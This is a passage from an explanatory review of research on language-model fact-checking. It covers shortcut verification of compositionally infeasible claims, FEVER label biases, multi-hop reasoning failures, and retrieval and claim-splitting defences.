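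They call the shortcut salient-constraint checking. Write c* for the most prominent assertion, meaning the one that a single piece of evidence addresses most directly. Then the shortcut is:

accept c if a single fact in E establishes c*; otherwise reject c

In the trial example, c* is the assertion about the tumour.

Older test sets can't distinguish these procedures. Their false claims are usually true claims with one conspicuous thing changed, such as a number, a name or the direction of a trend. The altered part is also the easiest to check, so both procedures find the error and reject the claim. Both also accept the true claims. A model could therefore get a perfect score by checking only one assertion in each claim.

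In a compositionally infeasible claim, one piece of evidence supports the most prominent part, but the evidence contradicts another part, usually one that a checker can judge only by combining facts. A checker that takes the shortcut of verifying only the prominent part accepts the claim, while one that follows the strict procedure of verifying every part rejects it.

Two members of the team had already examined what older tests require. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on about 30,000 claims from nine datasets, then kept the roughly 24,000 explanations whose verdict matched the dataset's label. Most involved finding a passage that matched the claim, and far fewer involved combining several pieces of information. The mix varied by dataset, and in one made up of news summaries, about half involved such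 combining. Dropping the explanations with wrong verdicts probably removed some of the harder claims, so the true share of simple matching may be lower.

### How a true claim becomes a false one

Liu and colleagues started from true claims in three datasets. The evidence is breast cancer trial reports in NLI4CT, tables from computer science papers in SciTab, and charts from such papers in SciVer. For each claim, GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, built a graph with three layers:

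- five observations, each a fact that a reader can take directly from the evidence
- three context statements, each combining at least two observations
- three interpretations, each combining at least two context statements

The model then altered one context statement or interpretation, left the observations unchanged, and wrote a false claim based on the alteration. In one chart, a system scored about 0.37 at one noise level, and the baseline scored about 0.22. The true claim was about that gap, while the false claim extended it to most of the noise levels shown. A checker who accepts the false claim makes an inductive mistake, like one who reads ten universities' pages and draws a conclusion about all universities.

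One team member checked all 685 claims that GPT-5-mini produced and kept 583. Most of the discarded claims were ambiguous. The checker could see the graph and the altered statement, and so knew where the error was supposed to be. Nobody measured whether a second checker would have agreed.

Two of the published examples suggest that some of the claims don't fit the design. GPT-5-mini had instructions to write claims that no single sentence could disprove, but one line of the trial's entry rules disproves the claim about enrolment. In the other example, the altered claim is that TVmax, a method that helps a model focus on parts of an image, consistently gives the highest accuracy in every setting. A version of TVmax scores highest in two of the table's three settings, but the table has no TVmax result for the third, so the evidence arguably neither proves nor disproves the claim. A FEVER annotator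 could have answered "not enough information", but this test has only two verdicts and treats unsupported and contradicted claims alike.

### Drops of 2 to 27 points

For each dataset, the team compared how often a model rejected ordinary false claims with how often it rejected compositionally infeasible ones. The table gives the drop from the first rate to the second and how often each model accepted true claims, averaged over the three datasets.

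| Model | Drop, clinical trials (points) | Drop, tables (points) | Drop, charts (points) | True claims accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 70.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 11.7 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.4 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3 | 8.0 | 14.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.7 | 14.0 | 8.4 | 65.5 |
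| o4-mini | 14.2 | 11.0 | 24.4 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 12.7 | 15.0 | 26.7 | 82.9 |

All eight models did worse on the new claims in every dataset. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the best overall score on the ordinary table claims but the largest drops on tables and charts.

Each group has only about 200 claims and each model ran only once, so chance alone could produce a difference of five or six points. None of GPT-5.4's drops is convincing by itself, but Gemini 3.0 Flash's are too large to be chance.

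A model that always used the shortcut would accept every compositionally infeasible claim, and none came close to that. Suppose a model uses the shortcut on a share s of claims and otherwise rejects false claims at its ordinary rate r. It then rejects the new claims at a rate of (1 − s) × r, which gives:

s = drop ÷ r

For Gemini 3.0 Flash on charts, s is 26.7 ÷ 87.3, or about 31%. For GPT-5.4 on tables, it is about 2%.

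Even these figures may overstate how often models take the shortcut. Liu and colleagues treat a drop as a sign that a model takes the shortcut by default, but a model that checked every part would also do worse on these claims if it sometimes made mistakes when combining facts.

They ruled out two simpler explanations. The new claims are longer than ordinary ones, so they reworded 50 ordinary false claims per dataset to be as long and as formal, and the models rejected about as many as before. They also had Gemini 3.0 Flash reword 50 of the new claims per dataset, in case GPT-5-mini favoured its own writing. GPT-5-mini's scores changed by up to 12 points, but in no consistent direction.

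Larger models had smaller drops on the table claims. The smallest model in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion parameters, rejected 86.5% of the ordinary false claims but only 27% of the new ones. At 32 billion parameters, the drop was 8 points on the table claims but still 20 points on clinical trials, and Liu and colleagues conclude that scale doesn't solve the problem. GPT-5.4's small drops suggest that the gap is nonetheless closing, and stronger models have come out since.

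### Supplying the facts, the combinations and the conclusions

A model with the right document could still miss the relevant fact, or find it but fail to combine it with other facts. To separate these errors, the team tested the eight models on the new claims again, each time giving them more of the correct graph.

The observations alone made no consistent difference. Models did about the same on clinical trials, slightly better on tables and worse on charts. Adding the context statements, which combine observations, moderately improved results on all three. With the interpretations as well, the models were nearly perfect on trials and tables. On charts they only did as well as they had without help, perhaps because the written descriptions interfered with reading the image.

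Liu and colleagues conclude that models have the facts but can't combine them. The result for the observations is good evidence of this, because the models were given the facts and had to combine them themselves. The later gains are less informative, because GPT-5-mini made each false claim by altering one context statement or interpretation, and the fuller graphs include the correct version of that statement. A model could therefore find the error by comparing two sentences. The team also report this experiment only for false claims, so part of the gain could come from models becoming more likely to reject any claim.

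The experiment tests how well the model finds facts in a document it already has. It doesn't test the search across Wikipedia that accounted for much of the failure in 2019.

### Stricter instructions reject true claims too

If models were merely being careless, telling them to check every part should help. The team tried this on Gemini 3.0 Flash with five sets of instructions. The plain one asked whether the evidence supported the claim. A lenient version told the model not to reject a claim just because evidence was missing, and a strict one told it to reject a claim if any part lacked support. The other two added a step to the lenient and strict versions in which the model first listed the parts of the claim. (A later section covers splitting claims as a defence.)

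To compare the results, they used two rates:

true positive rate = true claims accepted ÷ all true claims

false positive rate = false claims accepted ÷ all false claims

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of true claims a model accepts against the share of false claims it accepts, at different degrees of strictness. Making the model stricter moves it along the curve, because it accepts fewer claims of both kinds. If the model gets better at telling true claims from false ones, it moves above the curve, for example by accepting more true claims without accepting more false ones.

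Strict instructions made Gemini 3.0 Flash reject more of the compositionally infeasible claims but also more true ones, and lenient instructions did the reverse, so all five sets of instructions fell along a single tradeoff curve. Even when the model listed a claim's parts and applied the strict rule, it rejected compositionally infeasible claims less often than ordinary false ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was on the same curve with no special instructions. On clinical trials, Gemini 3.0 Flash accepted 86.1% of the true claims and 26.1% of the compositionally infeasible ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 75.7% and 13.8%. On an equal mix of true and infeasible claims, Gemini would be right 80% of the time and Claude 81%. A newsroom would prefer Claude if it cared more about not endorsing falsehoods than about not rejecting true statements.

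Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between model families to strictness rather than reasoning ability, but their results don't support this for all eight models. On the clinical trial claims, GPT-4o-mini accepted 71.3% of the true claims and 26.6% of the compositionally infeasible ones, which was worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both. GPT-5.4 accepted 80.2% and 11.3%, respectively, which was better than Claude on both, though by margins small enough to be chance.

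The team saw a similar trade-off when GPT-4o-mini checked its own answers to 198 graduate-level science questions. With strict instructions, it correctly identified the error in 24 of its wrong answers, up from 19. But it also rejected 30 of its 69 correct answers, up from 26.

### Are Claude models just more cautious?

Both Claude models had fairly small drops and accepted few true claims, only 52.6% on charts. Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training has made these models too ready to reject claims of any kind. They didn't test this explanation, and another of their results suggests a different one. They had a language model read the reasoning behind verdicts on clinical trial claims and score how thoroughly that reasoning checked every part of the claim, out of 100. On the compositionally infeasible claims, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 89.2, GPT-5-mini 88.0 and Gemini 3.0 Flash 84.9.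 If these scores are right, Claude may reject more of these claims because it checks more carefully. The scores are only moderately reliable, as their rank correlation with a person's scores on a sample of 50 was 0.47.

A test on real misinformation is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Claude models are generally cautious. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) tested models on 84 false health claims that each cite a real study and misrepresent it, for example by overgeneralising its findings. The models gave a verdict first with no evidence, then with the study's full text and detailed fact-checking instructions.

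| Model | Called correct, no evidence (%) | Called correct, full study (%) | Called incorrect, full study (%) | Not enough information, full study (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.54 | 15.87 | 74.60 | 9.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.70 | 38.55 | 44.58 | 15.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.73 | 15.48 | 76.19 | 7.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.76 | 23.81 | 73.41 | 2.78 |

When given the full study, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted more than twice as many false claims as GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted about as many as GPT-5, though its full-study figures come from a single run. Excessive caution therefore doesn't seem to be a trait of Claude models in general.

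All four models accepted more of the false claims with the study than without it. They may have recognised some claims from published fact-checks in their training text. The study then gave them a passage that resembles the claim, which is when salient-constraint checking goes wrong. Ghafoor and colleagues didn't test that explanation. They also included no true claims, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score.

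### When models accept too much and when they hold back

In 2019, Kim and Allan predicted that systems would make the opposite error, missing the evidence and answering "not enough information".

Systems of that time could also mislabel claims when they had the right evidence. For example, Hidey and colleagues added the unverifiable word "stage" to a claim that Taran Killam is an actor. Columbia's original system retrieved the right evidence but still got the label wrong. The published example doesn't include the system's label, but accepting the claim because Killam is an actor would be salient-constraint checking.

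Newer models also differ in which error they make more often. Even in the tests by Liu and colleagues, in 15 of the 24 pairings of a model with a dataset, the model rejected true claims more often than it accepted compositionally infeasible ones. On charts, GPT-5.4 rejected 44.1% of the true claims and accepted 12.3% of the compositionally infeasible ones.

Some open-weight models answer "not enough information" even more often. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested models on 300 real claims. Each came with evidence that annotators had collected, mixed with passages about other claims. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model labelled 186 claims correctly and a 27-billion-parameter one only 156, because the larger model answered "not enough information" 151 times, compared with 93 for the smaller one. It correctly labelled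 44 of the 105 supported claims, while the smaller model correctly labelled 72. The models ran with reasoning switched off, which may have made them more likely to answer "not enough information".

Models can also differ sharply on the same evidence. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that Mistral labelled 57 of 152 contradicted claims "support", compared with two for Qwen3. But Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" for 33.7% of the scientific claims whose correct label was "support". Some of this caution may have been justified, because the models read only the five sentences that a search had ranked highest.

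The kind of evidence also matters. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes language models that answer "supported" or "refuted" when the evidence is insufficient or mixed, although their instructions allow them to report that it is. With mixed evidence, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b made this error more often than any other model on one set of claims and less often than any other on a second set.

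Different instructions can change which error a model makes most often. Ghafoor and colleagues found that GPT-5, given the full study and short instructions, answered "not enough information" for 46.83% of the false health claims and accepted 20.63%. With detailed instructions, accepting false claims became its more common mistake.

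## Why models learn single facts better than combinations of facts

A verifier trained on FEVER gets little practice at combining facts. Hidey and colleagues found that 83.18% of the supported and refuted claims in the development set need only one piece of evidence, and that only 17.81% of all claims in the set contain a date. If dates and multiple pieces of evidence occurred independently, about 3% of claims would have both, and even fewer would relate the times of two events.

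FEVER can't be the whole explanation, because language models trained on far more text have a similar weakness. Many of them can recall two facts and still fail a question that combines them. Researchers have mostly looked for the cause by training small models on invented facts, so their results carry over only partly to the models that fact-checkers use.

### Labels that the wording gives away

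A model can guess many of FEVER's labels without any evidence. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT trained on the claims alone got 61.7% of the labels right, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. The classifier from UNC's winning system, which reads the evidence, did only about 8 points better than BERT.

Much of the clue comes from the way annotators made false claims. They altered true ones, often by adding a negation. Of the training claims that contain "did not", 83% are refuted, and for "yet to" the share is 90%. To find such phrases, Schuster and colleagues scored each pair of neighbouring words w against each label l:

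LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log [p(l | w) ÷ p(l)]

Here p(w, l) is the number of times the pair w occurs in claims with label l, divided by the total number of word pairs in the dataset. The fraction is how often the label occurs with the pair, divided by how often the label occurs overall. This measure, local mutual information, is high for pairs that are common and occur disproportionately with one label. Most of the top ten pairs for "refuted" were negative phrases, such as "failed to" and "unable to".

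BERT could also have recognised some claims as true, since it learned from Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues tested how much such knowledge helps by training an older model on the claims twice. It scored 57.3% when it started with word vectors learned from other text and 54.1% when it started with random vectors, so most of its success came from patterns in FEVER's wording.

Evidence still helps a lot. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 61.50% on claims alone and 88.93% with evidence. But a model can reach a high score by using the evidence for some claims and relying on the wording of others.

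Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test to remove the shortcut. In one refuted FEVER pair, the claim is that Telemundo is an English-language television network, and the evidence is that it is a Spanish-language one. They wrote a second pair with the languages switched, which is also refuted. Swapping the evidence between the two pairs produces two supported pairs. Each claim then appears once as supported and once as refuted, so a verdict based on the claim alone is right exactly half the time.

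Three classifiers trained on FEVER scored between 80.8% and 86.2% on its ordinary supported and refuted claims, but between 55.9% and 58.7% on the new pairs. Each classifier received the sentence it needed, so search errors did not cause the drop.

Wording may not explain the whole drop. Some of the invented evidence contradicts well-known facts, and a model might discount it because of what it had learned elsewhere. In one invented sentence, for example, the basketball player Magic Johnson played only for the Giants. Each claim also needs only one sentence of evidence, so the test shows that models neglected the evidence but doesn't measure how well they combine it.

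These results help to explain why Hidey and Diab's system often labelled claims correctly without finding all their evidence. Attack claims offer fewer clues in their wording. The Harrison claim, for example, has no telltale negation. Liu and colleagues' 2025 survey concludes from attacks such as the multi-hop temporal claims that many models rely on shallow heuristics rather than deep reasoning. The symmetric test supports this conclusion better than the attack scores do, which are weak support because the systems rarely had the evidence to reason about.

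### Knowing both facts but not the combination

Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" requires combining two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and his wife was Yoko Ono. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that language models can answer such questions by writing out the intermediate step but often fail when they have to answer immediately. The compositionality gap is the difference between a model's success on single facts and on questions that combine them.

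*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 20 two-hop chains, such as Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Together, the models answered 119 of 120 single-fact questions correctly, but only 35 of 60 questions that combined two facts. A typical error was to stop at the bridge entity, for instance by answering "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

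The gap varies with the model and the questions. In *Omanic* (2026), a model answering directly got only about 60% of multi-hop questions right when it had answered every single-fact question in the chain correctly. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models failed up to 18% of two-hop questions after answering both parts correctly.

One correct answer doesn't prove that a model reliably knows a fact, so some of these failures may still be failures of memory. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, used a stricter standard. They counted a chain only if the model gave consistent, correct answers to several wordings of each fact and also answered each sub-question correctly. Then:

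residual failure = chains that pass both checks but get a wrong final answer ÷ chains that pass both checks

Their 390 questions are about the dates of historical events, so this is the closest of these tests to temporal claims. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had similar reliability scores on single facts, from 88% to 90%. But on chains of two facts, Qwen3 failed none, Qwen2.5 failed 12% and DeepHermes failed 47%. The comparisons were easy because the events in each pair were more than 50 years apart. Each figure is based on 25 questions or fewer, but the gap between Qwen3 and DeepHermes is too wide to be due to chance.

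Yu and colleagues attribute such differences to training. Qwen3 was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check, and DeepHermes was trained to imitate written reasoning. To test this on a single model, they trained Qwen2.5 with reinforcement learning on chains of two and four facts. Its failure rate on four-fact chains fell from 69.8% to 24.5%, while its knowledge of single facts hardly changed. On eight-fact chains, which this training did not include, the rate fell only from 81.1% to 74.2%.

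The failure rates are somewhat too high, because 28% of the failures that Yu and colleagues examined were due to scoring or formatting.

### Two look-ups in one pass

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind BERT and GPT, is a stack of layers that each update a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every input word. The network produces its output only after the last layer, so a model that must answer immediately has to find both the bridge entity, which links the two facts, and the answer in one pass through the layers. If it finds the bridge entity in the lower layers, only the upper layers are left to retrieve the second fact.

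In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, so that prior knowledge could not help it. Each fact links one of 2,000 entities to another through one of 200 relations, just as "mother of" links a child to a parent.

The model saw every fact on its own, along with 273,600 two-hop examples that Zhang and colleagues built from only 95% of the facts. Those are the practised facts. The other 2,000, which the model saw only on their own, are the isolated facts. The team then tested the model on new two-hop questions of four types. The last column of the table gives the results for a modified network, described below.

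| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training | 100 |
| Isolated | Practised | Improved later in training | 97 |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance throughout | 97 |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance throughout | 84 |

The standard network had learned all the isolated facts, but it could use one only as the first step in a chain of facts, not as the last. Zhang and colleagues explain this with several experiments on the network's hidden states.

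They converted the states at each layer into the word the network would have produced at that point. The bridge entity had a high probability by the fifth layer, and the probability of the final answer rose in the layers above it.

They then replaced the hidden state for the bridge entity with the one the network forms when it reaches the same entity through a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. Later the answer stayed correct, first with states taken from practised facts and then with states from isolated ones. These two changes coincided with the improvements in the first two rows of the table. The network had learned to represent an entity the same way whichever fact led to it.

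When a network learns a fact on its own, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into an output word. In support of this, Zhang and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could predict the last layer's state from the fifth layer's almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. The upper layers had therefore never learned to look up an isolated fact, which they have to do in the second step of a two-hop question.

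If this account is right, teaching the isolated facts to the upper layers should help. Training those layers on the facts, fed in directly as hidden states and without any two-hop examples, substantially improved performance on the two failing types of question.

Their preferred remedy is a looped network, which runs the same four layers twice instead of running eight different ones, so what the layers learn about a fact on the first pass is available on the second. The looped network also worked on real facts in ordinary language, though less well. On questions ending in an isolated fact, it answered 79% correctly when the first fact was practised and 66% when the first fact was also isolated.

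### Practice does not transfer to new people

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit using sentences about 100,000 invented people, each with details such as a birthday, a university and a friend. A model could give single facts 97% of the time but scored about 1% on questions that required combining facts, such as when someone's friend was born.

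After training on added text that combined two facts about some of the people, the model answered up to 76% of new questions about those people correctly. Its accuracy on people who had never appeared in combined text stayed at 1% to 2% in all nine versions of the experiment. The added text taught the model about particular people rather than how to combine facts.

Sentences that named the bridge entity didn't help when used alone, but sentences that left it unnamed raised the score to 54%. The score on questions that needed three facts stayed at about 1%, even for the practised people.

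Looping may also be a fragile remedy. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, point out that controlled studies often train a model to predict only the answer, whereas a language model learns to predict every word. They tested both kinds of training, and with either one an ordinary looped network correctly answered no more than 1.2% of questions about entities it had not practised on. This may be because Zhang and Chen supplied two to four two-hop examples per fact, compared with about seven in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

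Zhang and Chen designed a looped network that passes the bridge entity to the second pass as a word rather than a hidden state. Their best version answered almost every question when trained to predict only the answer. When trained to predict every word, its accuracy on unpractised entities peaked at 78% on average, then fell to 49% by the end of training, with individual runs ending anywhere from 14% to 86%. The network could still recall both facts but failed at the second look-up, and Zhang and Chen don't know why.

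All three studies trained small models on artificial data. Karmim and colleagues' largest model had 774 million parameters, and Zhang and Chen's had a few million. The studies also tested facts that models recall from memory, whereas a fact-checking system normally gives its model the evidence. The findings apply most directly when such a system relies on memory, such as when it works out who "the director" in a claim is before it searches.

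### When the input contains both facts

Stating the facts in the input should make them easier to combine. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, models could combine newly learned facts without writing out steps if the facts appeared together in the prompt or in the same training document. They could also combine a newly learned fact with one from their original training.

Models that have had only their original training do much worse. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and tested them on a short puzzle. Three sentences give the birth years of three people. Three more each state that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the question asks for the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would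 score 33.3%.

No model reliably beat guessing. The 8-billion-parameter transformers came closest, at about 50%. That equals the score of a model that follows the link a quarter of the time and guesses otherwise:

(0.50 − 0.333) ÷ (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.25

Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the puzzle, which has the same structure as the Nerva claim. With the same amount of unrelated text, the transformers found a directly stated birth year at least 99.5% of the time.

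These are base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions or reason at length, and they had to answer immediately. Allen-Zhu argues that it is hard to add a skill through later training if the base model lacks it, and he recommends including simple two-hop examples early in training. The study did not give its own models this later training, so it can't show how many would have caught up.

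The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which did have later training, also struggled with facts in the prompt. Yu and colleagues gave it invented facts about families, places and numbers. It answered all the sub-questions correctly in only 36 of 165 cases. They report that it then got the main question wrong in 88.9% of those 36, but their results by question type add up to 28 failures, or 78%. Both rates are high, but 36 cases from one small model are limited evidence.

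A verifier trained on claims that combine facts can do better. HoVer's BERT model did when it had all the evidence, although the wording of the claims probably helped it.

### Frontier models that answer without written steps

The largest models of 2026 can combine several remembered facts without writing out intermediate steps. In an informal test posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, Subramani asked two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra, 24 handwritten questions. Each model answered each question at least 20 times. The instructions told the models to answer without any working, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning.

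Four of the questions form a series in which a description replaces a name, much as HoVer's workers lengthened their claims. All four ask for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and each question identifies that city less directly than the one before.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra (% right) | GPT-5.6 Sol (% right) |
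|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. Both should therefore manage two-hop chains, whereas the small models fail almost completely. The estimates are rough, since Subramani published no error bars, isn't sure the hop counts are right, and can't rule out that a model sometimes reached an answer without every step.

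Press reports describe Astra as a looped network. Subramani suspects that looping gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, as the explanation by Zhang and colleagues would predict. According to Subramani, OpenAI instead credits the model's greater intelligence. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes that the reporter may have misunderstood the technique. He adds that extra passes might reduce the need for written reasoning, but a larger network would have the same effect. Without access to the model, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

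### What writing out the steps repairs

In a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before its answer, a model writes out the bridge entity. That text becomes new input, so the model can start the second look-up from the bottom layer, where Zhang and colleagues found that it learns single facts. Each hop gets its own pass through the layers, which is roughly what a looped network provides internally.

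Longer reasoning removed most of the failures on Yu and colleagues' date questions. With thinking mode on, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 correctly answered 23 of the 32 questions it had previously got wrong on chains of four or more facts, and its failure rate on eight-fact chains fell from 92.3% to 23.1%. The ordinary setting already allowed up to four sentences of reasoning, so the comparison is between brief and extended reasoning.

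The benefit depended on the task. With thinking on, Qwen3 failed 4.0% of the questions on ordering events but 53.1% of the questions on which events came after a given one. The Harrison claim resembles the second task, but it involves only two events, while those questions had at least four candidates. GPT-5 ordered 43 presidents perfectly, which suggests that stronger models have less trouble.

A chain of thought can't make up for facts that the model has wrong. In *Omanic*, it helped less with each additional single-fact error, and with three errors it made essentially no difference (−0.7 points). It also doesn't guarantee that a model will check every part of a claim, since even recent models sometimes accept compositionally infeasible claims when given the evidence. It helps little with long counts when the items have no names to write down.

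The most common obstacle for a fact-checker is probably a missing page. A model reasoning step by step about Nerva can work out that it needs the province's area, but if the search didn't return that figure, the model has to recall it, search again or answer "not enough information".

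## Splitting the claim and searching in steps

By September 2025, researchers had published defences against 13 of the 53 known attacks on fact-checkers, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues. Three of these defences deal with misleading claims and cover 10 of the 38 attacks of that kind. Liu and colleagues call SubsetNum and multi-hop temporal claims unsolved.

Even 13 is a generous count, because it includes any attack that someone has tried to counter. Multi-hop temporal claims are included because Columbia's repaired system has rules for dates, although the system scored zero on those claims.

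Much of the failure in 2019 came from pages the search didn't find, so most research on multi-hop claims has focused on improving the search. Some systems search in steps, using what they find on one page to look for the next. Others split the claim into parts and check each one.

### Columbia's repaired system

Hidey and colleagues rebuilt their FEVER 2.0 entry around pointer networks, neural networks that pick items from a list one at a time, taking earlier picks into account. One picks pages from a list of candidates, and another picks up to five sentences from those pages.

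After picking each sentence, the network also predicts a verdict from the evidence so far. For the claim "Michelle Obama's husband was born in Kenya", it might first pick a sentence saying that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii. The right verdict is then "not enough information", because nothing yet connects him to Michelle Obama. Once the network picks a sentence about their marriage, the right verdict becomes "refuted" and stays that way. Training on these running verdicts gives the network five labels per claim instead of one. For its final answer, the system averages the probabilities from several steps.

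On the claims released for the fix phase, the results depended on the type of attack:

| Attack | Evidence found, before → after (%) | Right label, before → after (%) | FEVER score, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 29.07 → 45.35 | 55.81 → 33.72 | 19.77 → 17.44 |
| Conjunction | 92.0 → 92.0 | 16.95 → 40.68 | 16.95 → 40.68 |
| Unverifiable phrase | none needed | 48.0 → 80.0 | 48.0 → 80.0 |

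The repaired system was much better at judging claims with several parts when it already had the evidence or needed none. On multi-hop claims it found more evidence but gave fewer correct labels. Hidey and colleagues suggest that it may have learned patterns in the claims or labels instead of how claims relate to evidence.

The fall in accuracy is less damaging than it looks, because most of it is a drop in the share of claims that the system labelled correctly without the full evidence. This share, which is label accuracy minus the FEVER score, fell from about 36% to 16%. The more serious problem is that the system found the evidence for many more claims and its FEVER score still didn't rise.

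Across all attack types in the fix-phase data, the FEVER score rose by 7.16 points, to 43.36%. When Hidey and colleagues removed the date rules, which the next section covers, the score fell by 1.45 points. Removing the network that picks pages lowered it by another 2.05 points. The remaining 3.66 points came from other changes, such as choosing the sentences and the verdict together.

The system's resilience on the organisers' held-back attack claims rose from 32.92% to 36.61%, second only to Papelo's 37.31%. Its FEVER score on ordinary claims rose from 67.08% to 68.80%, according to the contest results of Thorne and colleagues.

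The system also never searches again after reading a page. It gathers candidate pages using the claim's words, and the pointer network can only choose among those. If that search misses the page on a bridge entity the claim doesn't name, the network can't select it.

### Searching until the proof has no gaps

*Natural Logic-guided Autoregressive Multi-hop Document Retrieval for Fact Verification* (Aly and Vlachos, 2022) describes AdMIRaL, a system that looks for new pages after reading the first ones. The paper illustrates the need for this with the false claim that an Iraqi comedian born in 1973 hosted the 66th Primetime Emmy Awards. The host was Seth Meyers, an American. The claim doesn't name him, and searching for Iraqi comedians leads to the wrong pages.

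AdMIRaL works in rounds:

1. An ordinary search finds some pages, and a ranking model keeps the five best sentences.
2. A language model goes through the claim phrase by phrase and pairs each phrase with something in those sentences.
3. If a phrase has no counterpart, another model reads the claim and the sentences and writes the title of a further page. A constraint on its output ensures that the page exists.
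4. If every phrase has a counterpart, the search stops.

The pairing is a proof in natural logic, a method of reasoning with ordinary phrases instead of formulas. The model marks each pair as equivalent, as a negation, as mutually exclusive alternatives, or as independent, meaning the evidence doesn't address that phrase. If any phrase is independent, the search continues. In the Emmy example, the page on the ceremony gives Meyers's name but not his nationality, so "by an Iraqi comedian" is independent, and the search continues to his own page, which gives his nationality.

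Aly and Vlachos tested the search on Columbia's attack claims. They measured recall, the share of the needed pages that appear in the first five results. Recall rose from 54% after the initial search to 74% for claims that need two pages, and from 77% to 86% across all the attack claims.

The proof probably contributed little to these gains. Most of the benefit came from searching again using the first sentences retrieved. On ordinary FEVER claims that need two pages, recall was 71% when the system used the proof to decide when to stop and 69% when it always ran every round. A perfect stopping rule would have reached 74%.

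Aly and Vlachos tested only the search, and Columbia's results show that finding more evidence doesn't guarantee better verdicts. They also note that natural logic is unsuitable for numbers and time ranges. Natural logic has a relation for containment, but AdMIRaL treats containment as a gap in the evidence. For example, AdMIRaL doesn't accept a sentence stating that Ryan Gosling has been to Tunisia as proof that he has been to Africa until another sentence places Tunisia in Africa.

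This rule would help with a SubsetNum claim at first, because the system would keep searching after finding the page on Nerva. But no page compares Nerva with Madhya Pradesh, so the system might never find text that matches "larger than". It could then keep searching until it ran out of rounds, even after finding all three sentences.

### The Nerva claim as a list of questions

A language model can write out the steps of a search as questions. For the claim that Nerva, Spain, is larger than Madhya Pradesh, a good list would be:

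1. Which province is Nerva in? (Huelva)
2. What is the area of Huelva? (10,148 km²)
3. What is the area of Madhya Pradesh? (308,252 km²)
4. Is Huelva smaller than Madhya Pradesh? (Yes, so the claim is refuted.)

Because the claim doesn't mention Huelva, a system that writes all its search queries at the start has to rely on its training for Nerva's location or search for something vague, such as "the area of the province that contains Nerva".

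An early mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose the system looks up which region contains Nerva and returns "Spain", which the claim already states. This is true, but Spain is larger than Madhya Pradesh, so the answer to question 4 becomes "no". The right verdict on that evidence is "not enough information", but a system might wrongly conclude that Nerva is larger and support the claim, even though it looked up every figure correctly. Errors also accumulate across steps, as they do in long lists. If four independent steps are each right 95% of the time, all four are right only 81% of the time.

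Splitting the claim into statements can also lose the relation between them. A model might produce "Nerva is in Spain", "Nerva has an area" and "Madhya Pradesh has an area". All three are true, but they leave out the comparison between the two areas, so a system that accepts a claim when every part has support would accept this false one. Similarly, a model could split the Harrison claim into his governorship, his death and Indiana's statehood, and lose the order of the events.

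Keeping the comparison as a separate part doesn't help either, because "Nerva is larger than Madhya Pradesh" is the original claim again. A SubsetNum claim contains only one assertion that is hard to check, so splitting it into assertions doesn't make it easier to check. The checker needs questions about facts that aren't in the claim.

### Rewriting each part after a first search

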